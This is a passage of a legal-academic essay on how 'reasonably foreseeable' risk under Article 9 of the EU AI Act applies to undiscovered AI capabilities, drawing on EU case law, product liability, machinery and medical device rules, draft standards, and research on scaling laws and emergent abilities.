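In *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Fabian Teichmann draws on the precautionary principle, which allows public authorities in the EU to act against a possible danger before science has confirmed it. He argues that foreseeability depends on what a reasonable provider ought to predict, given the current understanding of how people behave and where the system will be used. He combines this test with the "state of the art", which Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take into account. When better methods become established, providers have to adopt them, so the standard rises over time.

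Teichmann applies the state of the art mainly to measures that reduce risks, but he includes testing practices among them. His argument extends easily to foresight. If a new way of testing for hidden inferences became routine in 2029, a risk that no reasonable provider could have found in 2027 would become reasonably foreseeable. Since the risk management process runs for the whole life of the system, the provider would have to re-examine the system for that risk.

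This reading suits a technology that changes quickly, but it is only as strict as the state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call the term "state of the art" so vague that it is circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. They quote a Commission draft that defined it by "consolidated findings" and added that it need not include research still at an experimental stage. Some elicitation methods are still at that stage. In medical devices, the term seems to mean something close to good industry practice. But industry practice can get worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept so that OpenAI would not outcompete it.

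The EU courts have also set limits on precaution. In 1998 the Council withdrew authorisation for certain antibiotics that farmers were adding to animal feed to promote growth, because it feared that resistance to the drugs would pass from animals to people. The manufacturers Pfizer and Alpharma sued, and both lost on the same day. The reasoning in Pfizer's case matches that in the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) almost word for word.

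The Court of First Instance held that the Council did not have to wait for the harm to occur, or for conclusive evidence that it would. But a preventive measure could not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on scientifically unverified conjecture. The risk had to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". The court also rejected the idea of zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. How much risk is too much depends on the circumstances, including how severe the effects would be and whether they could be reversed.

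These judgments allow for risks that nobody has proved but that people have good reason to suspect, and many undiscovered abilities of AI models pose risks of this kind. Suppose researchers had shown that several other language models could infer illnesses from ordinary writing. Nobody would have confirmed the risk for the hiring program, but data would support it. If nobody had seen anything similar in any model, the risk would have been hypothetical at that point. On this approach, evidence about related models can make a risk foreseeable before anyone has tested the product.

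The antibiotics cases are an imperfect comparison for Article 9 because they were about what a public authority *may* do, while Article 9 is about what a company *must* do. The court's permission for authorities to act early on uncertain risks does not oblige providers to do the same. The court's limit on relying on hypothetical risks applies more easily to Article 9. It protected companies from losing an authorisation based on a guess, and a provider facing a fine for a risk it missed has a similar interest. The authority should at least have to point to data that existed when the provider made its assessment.

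### How specifically to describe the risk

To apply any of these readings, one must first describe the risk, and the outcome can depend on that description. The event in the hiring example fits at least four descriptions.

| Description | In the hiring case | What the provider could do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| A specific capability | The model infers chronic illness from a CV's wording and gaps | Test for that inference, or hide the gaps from the model |
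| A kind of capability | The model infers personal characteristics that a text does not mention | Test for a list of such characteristics |
| A kind of harm | The program puts ill applicants at a disadvantage | Compare outcomes for applicants with and without illnesses |
| A surprise of some sort | The model can do something that nobody has tested for | Limit its data and tools, and prepare to watch it closely |

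If the test used the specific description, Article 9 would cover little beyond risks that had already materialised somewhere, because almost any event becomes unforeseeable when described in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted that this model would react to an eleven-month gap followed by part-time work. Providers would naturally still prefer the specific description, and there is a respectable argument for it. They can hardly estimate how probable or severe a harm is without knowing what might happen, and a specific description tells them in advance what the law expects.

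The law of negligence often accepts a more general description. In the British case Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), boys playing at an unattended manhole knocked a paraffin lamp into it. The lamp exploded, and one of them was severely burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but a child being burned by the lamp was foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. The case is not binding on how the Act is interpreted, and it concerned compensation rather than risk management. Its logic still fits the hiring example rather well, because the harm to ill applicants was easier to foresee than its cause.

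If risks are described in general terms, the dispute becomes how broad the category should be. "Discrimination" is so broad that every hiring program foreseeably poses the risk, and a provider could satisfy the duty by writing the word in its risk file. "Inferring illness from gaps in a CV" is too specific. The description needs to fall somewhere in between, and the Act does not say how to choose it.

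Everyone who works with large models knows that they sometimes do things their developers did not expect. The best argument for treating this general risk as foreseeable is that it gives providers a reason to act. A provider can limit the model's data and tools, release the model to a few customers first, and make sure that it can switch the model off. It also has a reason to pay for open-ended testing, since it knows that its list of risks is incomplete.

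The objection is that "surprises occur" gives the provider nothing definite to mitigate. It does not specify a harm, a victim or a probability. A provider could never show that it had dealt with the risk, because another surprise would always be possible. And if every unknown ability counts as foreseeable because unknown abilities are foreseeable in general, the words "reasonably foreseeable" no longer exclude anything. The antibiotics judgments also support the objection, since a bare expectation of surprises is close to the conjecture that the court refused to accept.

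The objection is a good reason not to hold a provider responsible for a particular harm merely because surprises are common. It is a weaker reason not to require general precautions, since a provider can take them without knowing which harm will occur, and an authority can check that it has.

It would be sensible to use the most general description of the risk that still points to a particular precaution. In the hiring case, that description is harm to ill applicants, because this tells the company which groups to compare. Naming the specific capability adds little that the company needed to know in advance. Article 9(3) offers some support for this approach because it excludes risks that a provider cannot reasonably reduce, so a description that suggests no way to reduce the risk is of little use in the process. This argument rests on the Article's structure, however, and no court or authority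 has adopted it.

### Judging the provider afterwards

Authorities and courts will usually consider foreseeability after something has gone wrong. People who know that an event happened tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, an effect the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described in 1975 as hindsight bias. In 1988, Baron and Hershey found a related "outcome bias", in which people judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew.

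Article 9 is especially open to both, because it depends on two forecasts: which risks were reasonably foreseeable, and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The people reviewing those forecasts may have little technical knowledge and find it hard to believe that a company did not know what its own product could do. The choice of description makes this worse, because a judge who knows that the program marked down people with gaps in their CVs can easily find a description under which the company should have foreseen it.

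If providers expect courts to treat every serious harm as foreseeable, some may give up useful products. Others may decide that careful testing is pointless because it won't protect them.

EU law already requires judges to assess a decision from the position of the person who made it. In the case about Alpharma's antibiotic, the Court of First Instance assessed the Council's decision in the light of the facts that "were or should have been available" at the time. The words "should have been" stop a decision-maker from benefiting from its own failure to look. But judges who are told to disregard later knowledge still have it, and it may influence their assessment.

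One proposal therefore borrows from the business judgment rule, a doctrine of company law that began in the United States and has spread to many other countries. Under this rule, courts ask whether a director acted in good faith, in the company's interests and on the basis of sufficient information. They do not second-guess a decision because it turned out badly. A court applying the same approach to Article 9 would examine how the provider reached its conclusion about whether the risk was foreseeable, rather than decide that question for itself.

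Good faith would rule out "metrics shopping", where a provider tries several measures of fairness and reports the one that makes its product look best. The provider would have to explain why it chose its measures and how they relate to the ones it left out. Whether the provider has sufficient information would depend partly on how the company is organised, for instance whether a tester's worrying result reaches the people who decide on the release. The main evidence would be the technical documentation that the Act already requires.

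The business judgment rule was made to protect directors when they take risks with the company's own money. The shareholders who bear the losses also get the profits, but rejected job applicants get nothing from the hiring company's success. The rule also normally covers business choices, not compliance with legal duties. Supporters of the proposal accept these differences but reply that hindsight is the same problem in both settings.

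EU courts give the EU institutions similar latitude. In the antibiotics cases, the Court of First Instance checked the Council's complex scientific assessments only for manifest errors, but required the Council to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially. The court deferred because the Treaty makes the institutions responsible for such decisions, whereas no treaty makes a software company responsible for deciding how much discrimination is acceptable.

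The most common worry is that judging the process rewards paperwork. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) warns that the Act's procedures could turn oversight by company directors into what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which documents replace judgment. If directors rely on AI systems that they neither understand nor question, the business judgment rule may protect "not discretion, but abdication". The paper supports keeping the rule, but only where people still exercise real judgment. It is about directors who use AI, not how courts should review Article 9, but a provider could abuse a process test in the same way by commissioning a long risk assessment, filing it and releasing the product unchanged.

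A process test also cannot fully avoid the question of foreseeability. Suppose the hiring company's file contains two hundred pages on differences between men and women and nothing on health. The company may have acted in good faith, but whether it had *sufficient* information depends on whether it should have looked at health. To decide that, a court needs one of the readings that the process test was supposed to replace.

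The proposal would be more convincing if courts looked for signs that the process had an effect, such as tests that weren't designed for the product to pass, results that led the provider to change the product, or a postponed release. They could also ask an independent expert, who isn't told what happened after launch, to assess the provider's testing plan using only what people knew at the time. If the expert suggests comparing outcomes for ill applicants, the provider will find it hard to argue that the problem was foreseeable only in hindsight.

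## How other EU product laws treat unknown risks

A court interpreting "reasonably foreseeable" in Article 9 will probably look at how other EU product laws handle unknown risks. Long before language models existed, makers of medicines, machines and medical devices were arguing that nobody could have known about a defect. The laws differ in what someone must have been able to foresee or discover, and in the point in time at which this is judged.

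| Law | What must be foreseeable or discoverable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | The risk, if "reasonably foreseeable" | Throughout the system's life |
| Product Liability Directive | The defect, using the most advanced accessible knowledge | Until the manufacturer gives up control of the product |
| Machinery Regulation | The hazard, as "an intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour | When the machine goes on the market |
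| Medical Device Regulation | The hazard, if "foreseeable" | Throughout the device's life |

### Liability for defects nobody knew about

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

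The directive would rarely help the applicants in the hiring case. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a rejected applicant would normally need to show medically recognised psychological harm. It fits another invented case better, in which a company sells an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. The app is supposed to rely on blood sugar readings but, unknown to anyone at the company, its language model can also infer from the wording of a user's messages that she has been drinking. The app then lowers her recommended dose too far, and she ends up in hospital.

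Under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. The same list limits the use of the product and the effect of other products to what is "reasonably foreseeable", but it does not limit learning in this way. A manufacturer therefore cannot establish that its product was safe merely by showing that it did not foresee what the product would learn. A recital supports this reading, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

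This provision clearly covers an ability that arrives with an update. It fits less well if the model had the ability from the start, because the product then gained no new ability after release. In that case, the insulin user would rely on the app's technical features and on the ordinary expectation that a dosing app will not recommend dangerous doses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove a defect, the court must presume the defect once she shows that it is likely, though the company can rebut the presumption.

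The company can still use the "development risk defence", which lets it avoid liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the closest EU product law comes to excusing a company for unknown capabilities, and its scope depends on whose knowledge counts.

### The most advanced accessible knowledge

The main authority is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, which concerned the same defence in the 1985 directive. Britain's version depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission argued that this turned liability without fault into liability for negligence, because a producer could avoid liability by showing it had taken its industry's usual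 precautions.

The Court held that the test is the state of knowledge in general, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", rather than the usual practice of an industry. The law presumes that the producer was informed of that knowledge, but it must have been "accessible" when the product went into circulation. The Court still dismissed the Commission's case, because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply their law wrongly.

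The Court left national courts to decide what "accessible" means. Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the Court, had contrasted research in an international English-language journal with research that an academic in Manchuria publishes in a local Chinese-language journal. A modern equivalent of the Manchurian research might be a testing method that one AI developer keeps secret. Other companies could hardly have used it, so it should not count against the maker of the insulin app. A method described in a public paper would count, even if no maker of medical apps had read the paper.

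The English case A v National Blood Authority (2001) limits the defence further. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first had no test to identify it. The High Court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the infection in a particular bag. By the same logic, if researchers had shown that language models infer drinking from people's messages, the app's maker could not argue that it had no way to detect this in its own model. Knowing only that models sometimes surprise their developers would probably not rule out the defence, because that knowledge does not identify any defect.

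### Knowledge that arrives after release

Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge available when the product went into circulation counted. The new directive also counts knowledge that becomes available while the product is "within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control while it can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else. For an app that runs on the manufacturer's own servers, control can last until the manufacturer shuts it down.

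Suppose the insulin app goes on sale in 2027, when no known test could reveal the inference. Researchers publish a suitable test in 2029, and the user goes into hospital in 2030. The old rule would excuse the company, but the new one probably would not. The directive joins the two periods with "or", so the company could argue that it need only prove the defect was undiscoverable in 2027. But that argument would give the added words no effect, and it fits badly with the rule on defectiveness, under which courts judge a product as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control.

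The company also cannot argue that the defect arose only after release if the cause was a software update within its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Member states may remove the development risk defence. A state that already had such a rule under the old directive, as Finland and Luxembourg did, may keep it by notifying the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants to introduce a new one must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it in the public interest and keep it proportionate. It must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. The maker of the insulin app could have a defence in one country but not in another. Article 9 gives member states no such option because it is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

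### Should Article 9 use the same benchmark?

There is a reasonable case for reading the Court's test into Article 9, because both laws concern product safety and a provider should not benefit from ignoring published research. The test would also suit the continuous process that article requires.

But the two laws have different purposes. A court deciding liability starts from an injury, so it already knows which defect to consider and only has to decide whether anyone could have discovered it. A provider carrying out its duties under Article 9 has no injury to start from and has to choose among thousands of possible tests. Liability without fault also spreads the cost of accidents, because the manufacturer can insure itself and raise its price. A breach of Article 9, by contrast, is a wrong for which an authority can impose a fine. Fining a small company for not using the most advanced method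 in the world would be harsh, and the word "reasonably" suggests that the legislators did not intend this.

The Court's test is more useful as an upper limit on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. If no accessible knowledge could have revealed a risk, a provider probably could not reasonably have foreseen it, as long as the risk is described in the same detail under both laws. But a discoverable risk is not always reasonably foreseeable. A defect may be discoverable only through an experiment so expensive that no reasonable provider would run it. The provider could then comply with Article 9 and still have to pay compensation.

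A breach of the AI Act could also help someone claim compensation under the liability directive. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. Article 9 will probably count as such a requirement once it applies. A claimant with a plausible case can also demand relevant evidence, such as the company's risk management file, and the court presumes a defect if the company withholds it. The first judgment on what "reasonably foreseeable" means in Article 9 could therefore come from a compensation claim.

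### Machines that change as they learn

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, addresses learning products more directly. It applies from 20 January 2027, before Article 9 of the AI Act does. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that, when the machine goes on the market, are foreseeable as "an intended evolution" of its "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic".

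A warehouse robot might learn to sort parcels faster. Its designers intend it to speed up, so they must assess collisions at the higher speed even though the robot is slow when delivered. If it also learns to save time by throwing light parcels across the aisle, the rule does not cover that hazard, because nobody intended the behaviour. Most capabilities that surprise AI developers are also unintended, and an ability that a model had all along does not count as an evolution.

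The machinery rule is only weak evidence that Article 9 excludes unintended changes. It shows that the legislators knew how to write about self-evolving products, which they did not do in Article 9. But the machinery rule covers what is foreseeable at release, whereas Article 9 requires the provider to keep reviewing its assessment. Article 9 also covers risks in general, not only those that follow from an intended change.

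Machinery law also deals with unknown risks by restricting what the machine can do. The manufacturer starts its assessment by determining the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The control system of a self-evolving machine must then keep it within its defined task and movement space. For example, a manufacturer does not have to predict that a robot will throw objects if the robot cannot throw anything beyond a fence.

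This works because a machine has a bounded set of functions, whereas each new request to a general-purpose model can amount to a new task. Systems built on such models fall somewhere between the two. The hiring program comes close to a fenced robot if employers can only upload CVs and read scores, although these limits do not stop the model from drawing a harmful inference while doing its assigned job. The comparison is much less useful if the program has a chat window or a connection to other software.

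The legislators were wary of machines that learn. A European Parliament summary lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour among six categories that require third-party assessment, alongside vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Under the AI Act, by contrast, providers of hiring software assess their own compliance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Most of the Act, including Article 9, will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 9 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment left the Machinery Regulation's rule on intended evolution unchanged, so the Commission will have to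 add a duty modelled on Article 9 to the same annex. How it connects the two could help show what it thinks "reasonably foreseeable" means.

### Medical devices

The Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, is the EU product law most similar to Article 9 of the AI Act. Manufacturers must identify "known and foreseeable" hazards, evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, control those risks and keep reviewing them. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also said "known and foreseeable", but the legislators later added "reasonably". The medical wording is therefore stricter, so a court should be careful about applying medical practice to Article 9 without adjustment.

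The medical rules are also clearer about what happens after release. The manufacturer must evaluate how information from production and use affects its list of hazards, its risk estimates and the overall risk, and then change its control measures if necessary. Article 9 requires the evaluation but, on the narrow reading, not the change. This difference can support either side, because the AI Act follows the same model and its drafters may have taken the duty to make changes for granted or knowingly left it out.

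Under ISO 14971, the international standard that most device makers follow, manufacturers must use this feedback to check for hazards they had not recognised and for changes in the state of the art. The Regulation separately requires many manufacturers to follow up with patients after a device is released, partly to identify previously unknown side effects. Medical device law thus treats testing before release as unable to reveal every risk.

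Medical device law can accept unknown risks more easily because it weighs risks against benefits. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the "benefit-risk ratio". A patient may accept some chance of an unknown side effect from an implant that keeps her alive. In the hiring case, the employer gets most of the benefit while the applicants bear the risk. If Ebers is right that the AI Act generally leaves no room for weighing usefulness against risk, this part of the medical approach is even harder to transfer.

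Some providers will have to satisfy both laws. The insulin app is a medical device and, if it needs third-party assessment, also a high-risk AI system. Article 9(10) lets its maker combine the two risk management processes. The EU's 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. If the Commission did this for Article 9, medical AI would fall under the stricter phrase "known and foreseeable". But medical device law is about health and safety, so it may not offer equal protection against an app that deduces private facts about its users.

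The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, applies to consumer products that more specific laws do not cover. It requires products to be safe under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" and lists evolving and learning functions among the factors to consider when assessing safety. Foreseeability here concerns how people use the product, as it does in the AI Act's definition of misuse. The Regulation therefore gives little guidance on how hard a manufacturer must search for an unknown ability.

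### The draft standard on AI risk management

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a counterpart to ISO 14971 for Article 9, the draft standard prEN 18228. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which includes a sample of the May 2026 draft, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. The German standards institute DIN scheduled the public consultation in Germany for 11 September to 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

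CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft gets a positive result in the consultation, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. prEN 18228 may therefore change little before it is published, and objections to how it handles unknown hazards might not be addressed until the second edition.

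The draft borrows heavily from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Its chapters on identifying hazards, controlling risks and reviewing information after release follow nearly the same sequence. ISO 14971 also has a separate step for benefit-risk analysis. The draft's table of contents has no such step, and its absence fits Ebers's reading of the Act.

Several of the draft's definitions matter for unknown capabilities:

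- **State of the art** means what people generally accept as good practice, and does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". The Court's test in C-300/95 extends to the most advanced accessible knowledge. A provider could follow the draft, miss an ability that only an experimental method would reveal, and later lose the development risk defence because a paper had described the method.
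- **Testing** means activities that help with the "discovery and evaluation" of a product's properties. Discovery could include open-ended elicitation, although a definition does not oblige anyone to do it.
- **Harm** includes interference with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no detriment and never finds out.

The definition of harm could change what the company has to check in the hiring case. If inferring an illness from a CV interferes with the applicant's privacy, the inference is itself a harm, whether or not it affects the ranking. The company would then have to check whether the program can infer illnesses. Comparing outcomes for ill and healthy applicants would not be enough, because the program could treat both groups equally and still make the inference.

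The draft also repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds a note that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

### What a presumption of conformity would settle

Article 40 of the Act gives systems that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity. The Council of the European Union's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) describes this as a "right to presume" compliance. The presumption cannot apply to prEN 18228 until CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

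Once that happens, the presumption would settle many arguments about method. A provider that had followed the standard's steps, kept the required file and applied its acceptance criteria would not have to defend its method from scratch. An authority that disagreed would have to show that the provider had departed from the standard or that the presumption should not hold.

Following the standard would not settle whether the provider had found the right hazards. If the hiring company followed every heading but its list of hazards covered only sex and age, it would claim the presumption of conformity. The authority would answer that a competent search would have included health, so the company had not properly identified hazards as the standard requires and could not rely on the presumption. The parties would still disagree about what was reasonably foreseeable.

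The standard cannot give the Act's words a binding meaning either. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what they mean, and in James Elliott Construction (2016) it held that it can also interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. In a compensation claim, following the standard would be useful evidence of care, but taking care is not a defence when liability does not depend on fault. The EU's liability directive excuses a defect that results from complying with "legal requirements", but harmonised standards are voluntary.

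## Predicting capabilities that appear with scale

Every reading of "reasonably foreseeable" depends on what a competent person could have known about a model in advance. For an ability that appears in a larger model, this depends partly on how well anyone can predict a large model's performance by studying small ones. Since about 2020, researchers have been able to predict the training loss. Predicting whether a model will manage a particular task has been much harder, although the methods improved considerably in 2026.

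### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. Its training loss measures how far off those predictions are, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a formula that links the loss to the size of the training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version, which in simpler notation is:

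loss = E + A / p^a + B / d^b

Here, p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and d is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Researchers estimate E and the other constants from small models, then insert the large model's p and d to predict its loss.

The computing power, or compute, that a training run needs is proportional to p times d. If a developer splits compute optimally between a bigger model and more data, the part of the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a+b). If a and b are both 0.3, for example, that power is −0.15, so ten times as much compute multiplies this part of the loss by about 0.71, and a hundred times as much roughly halves it.

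In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a power-law curve as model size, training data and computing power increase. The trend holds over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. But because the loss is averaged over all sorts of text, a single ability may barely affect it. If a model became able to infer illnesses from CVs, the effect on its average error across web pages, novels and computer code would probably be too small to notice.

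### The dispute over emergence

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of emergent abilities in language models, in a paper that collected tasks on which models had improved suddenly as they grew. The part of their definition that matters most to a forecaster, quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), is that such abilities "cannot be predicted by simply extrapolating the performance improvements on smaller-scale models".

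Wei and colleagues also used a practical test for emergent abilities, which *Emergence* (2025) reproduces. They put a few solved examples in the prompt and asked the model to solve another. An ability counted as emergent if models scored about as well as random guessing up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Scale could mean compute, parameters or training data.

Three-digit addition is an example of a capability that appeared with scale. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Nobody would have predicted the third result from the first two alone. However, no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters was tested in that series, so the rise may have been less abrupt than it looks. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Wei and colleagues with documenting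 over 100 emergent abilities, and places the threshold for arithmetic at the 13-billion-parameter model, even though that model still got 92% of these sums wrong.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. If only a completely correct sum earns a point, a model that gets two of the three digits right scores the same as one that gets none. Hong and Hong (2025) report in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that Schaeffer and his co-authors found most of the curves became smooth when replotted with continuous measures, but accepted that some real jumps might exist. Krakauer and colleagues add that other researchers doubt how generally the smoothing works.

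A smooth improvement in a model can look like a jump. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability q^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
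| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task, raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.80 adds three correct steps on average, but the model still fails the whole task almost nine times out of ten. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds less than one correct step and turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A tester who gave the 0.50 model 200 such tasks and counted only complete solutions would see no successes about four times out of five, the same result as for a model that could not do any of the steps.

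Both sides of the debate over metrics could be right about the same models. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks this debate misses the point. He considers the abilities of neural networks emergent in the same way as many phenomena in physics and biology, which simple parts produce together but which nobody can derive from those parts. Article 9 does not depend on which view is correct. For the law, it is more useful to ask, as Krakauer and colleagues do, what "cannot be predicted" means. An ability may be unpredictable for someone who has only pass-or-fail scores but fairly predictable for someone who has recorded each step.

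### Choosing the measure in advance

To predict an ability, researchers have to start recording progress towards it before it appears. Once it has appeared, they can test a series of old models on one measure after another until they find one that rose steadily. Before then, they have to guess which task will matter, break it into steps and write down the right answer to each. They also need to know how the steps combine. If a model gets 95% of steps right, a forecaster who thinks the task takes five steps will expect the model to succeed 77% of the time, while one who thinks it takes thirty will expect 21%.

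A smooth measure can therefore help predict when an ability will appear, but only if someone has already thought of the ability. In the hiring case, testers could have recorded how much probability successive models gave to the correct illness after reading a CV, and they might have seen it rise gradually. They didn't take this measurement because they weren't thinking about illness.

Harm also often depends on full success, which is what a pass-or-fail score measures. Many attacks on computers gain the attacker nothing unless every step works. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks were web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The experimenters could not repeat the result with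 Chrome, and a failed attack steals no files, however close it came to working. For a risk like this, a partial-credit score is a useful warning, but someone still has to convert it into a chance of success.

Discrimination, by contrast, can grow gradually. A model that predicts illness only slightly better than chance can already push some ill applicants down the list, and the effect grows as the predictions improve. With enough applicants, the provider of the hiring program could catch this early by comparing outcomes, whereas a company worried about break-ins might see nothing until the attacks worked. Providers don't need to know much about the model to work out whether a harm is likely to grow gradually or appear suddenly.

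### Why task forecasts stayed poor

Schaeffer and other colleagues returned to the subject in 2024 to explain why forecasts for particular tasks were still so unreliable. They studied multiple-choice tests, which developers use widely. A scaling law can predict how probable the correct answer becomes as models grow. But the test score depends on whether the correct answer is more probable than each wrong one, and the probabilities of the wrong answers also change as models grow.

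Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 15%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%, so it gets the question wrong even though the correct answer has become more likely. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, a forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers on each question, and the link between performance and scale gets weaker at every stage of the calculation.

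Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nicholas Lourie and others in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, and on others, performance falls and then rises as models grow. Well-chosen metrics make these patterns more regular but do not remove them.

Models trained with similar compute can perform very differently because of what developers do to them after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates how well the best models with a given amount of compute perform, instead of trying to predict each model's score. For risk management, this upper boundary may well be more useful than an average, since the provider needs to know what the model might be capable of in skilled hands. However, the method only covers tasks that have a benchmark.

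### Getting a signal from small models

Small models score close to zero on hard tests, so their scores are consistent with almost any forecast of how larger models will perform. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to solve this problem by fine-tuning small models on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they could estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

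van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, predicted much further ahead by giving the models hints. They used three kinds:

- they showed the model the first part of a worked solution;
- they showed it the whole solution with some of the words blanked out;
- they let a stronger "teacher" model influence each word that the weaker model wrote.

With enough help even weak models get some answers right, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. More help also acts much like more compute. The forecasters fit a single curve to both:

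accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × S(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the base-10 logarithm of the compute and H is the size of the hint. S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and F, L and A set the floor and ceiling of the accuracy. If C's coefficient β₁ is 2 and H's coefficient β₂ is 4, a hint of 0.5 adds as much to the sum inside S as one unit of C, or ten times the compute. A small model with that hint should therefore perform about as well as a model trained with ten times the compute and given no hint. To forecast a large model's score on the real test, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

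They tried this on Delphi, a series of models that differ in little except scale, using a test of school maths problems called GSM8K. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 operations scored 2% or less. The largest, at 10^23, scored 25.9%. They also tried it on families of models that companies had released, using two harder tests: AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

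| What they forecast | Models used for the forecast | Error without hints | Error with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi model on GSM8K | Up to 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the target | 13 points | Under 3 points |
| Largest Qwen2.5 model on AIME | The two smallest in the family | 88.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Median over all families and tests | Various | 21 points | 4.3 points |

The ordinary method predicted a score of almost 100% for the Qwen2.5 model, but the true score was 12%. On Delphi, its prediction was still 12 points too low even with more compute, using models up to a tenth of the target's size.

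This is the best evidence so far that developers can foresee an ability that small models do not visibly have. It has limits, several of which the researchers point out. Only Delphi is a proper series trained on one recipe. The method needs a test with a verified, worked solution to every problem, and it has not been tried on safety tests, where they think it would be especially worthwhile. The large models already existed, so these were forecasts of known results, although the curves were fitted without those results.

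The main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero without hints, since predicting another zero would be trivial. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means the median error gives little information about how often hints would lead a provider to expect an ability that never appears. A provider would want to know how often this happens when deciding how much to spend on precautions.

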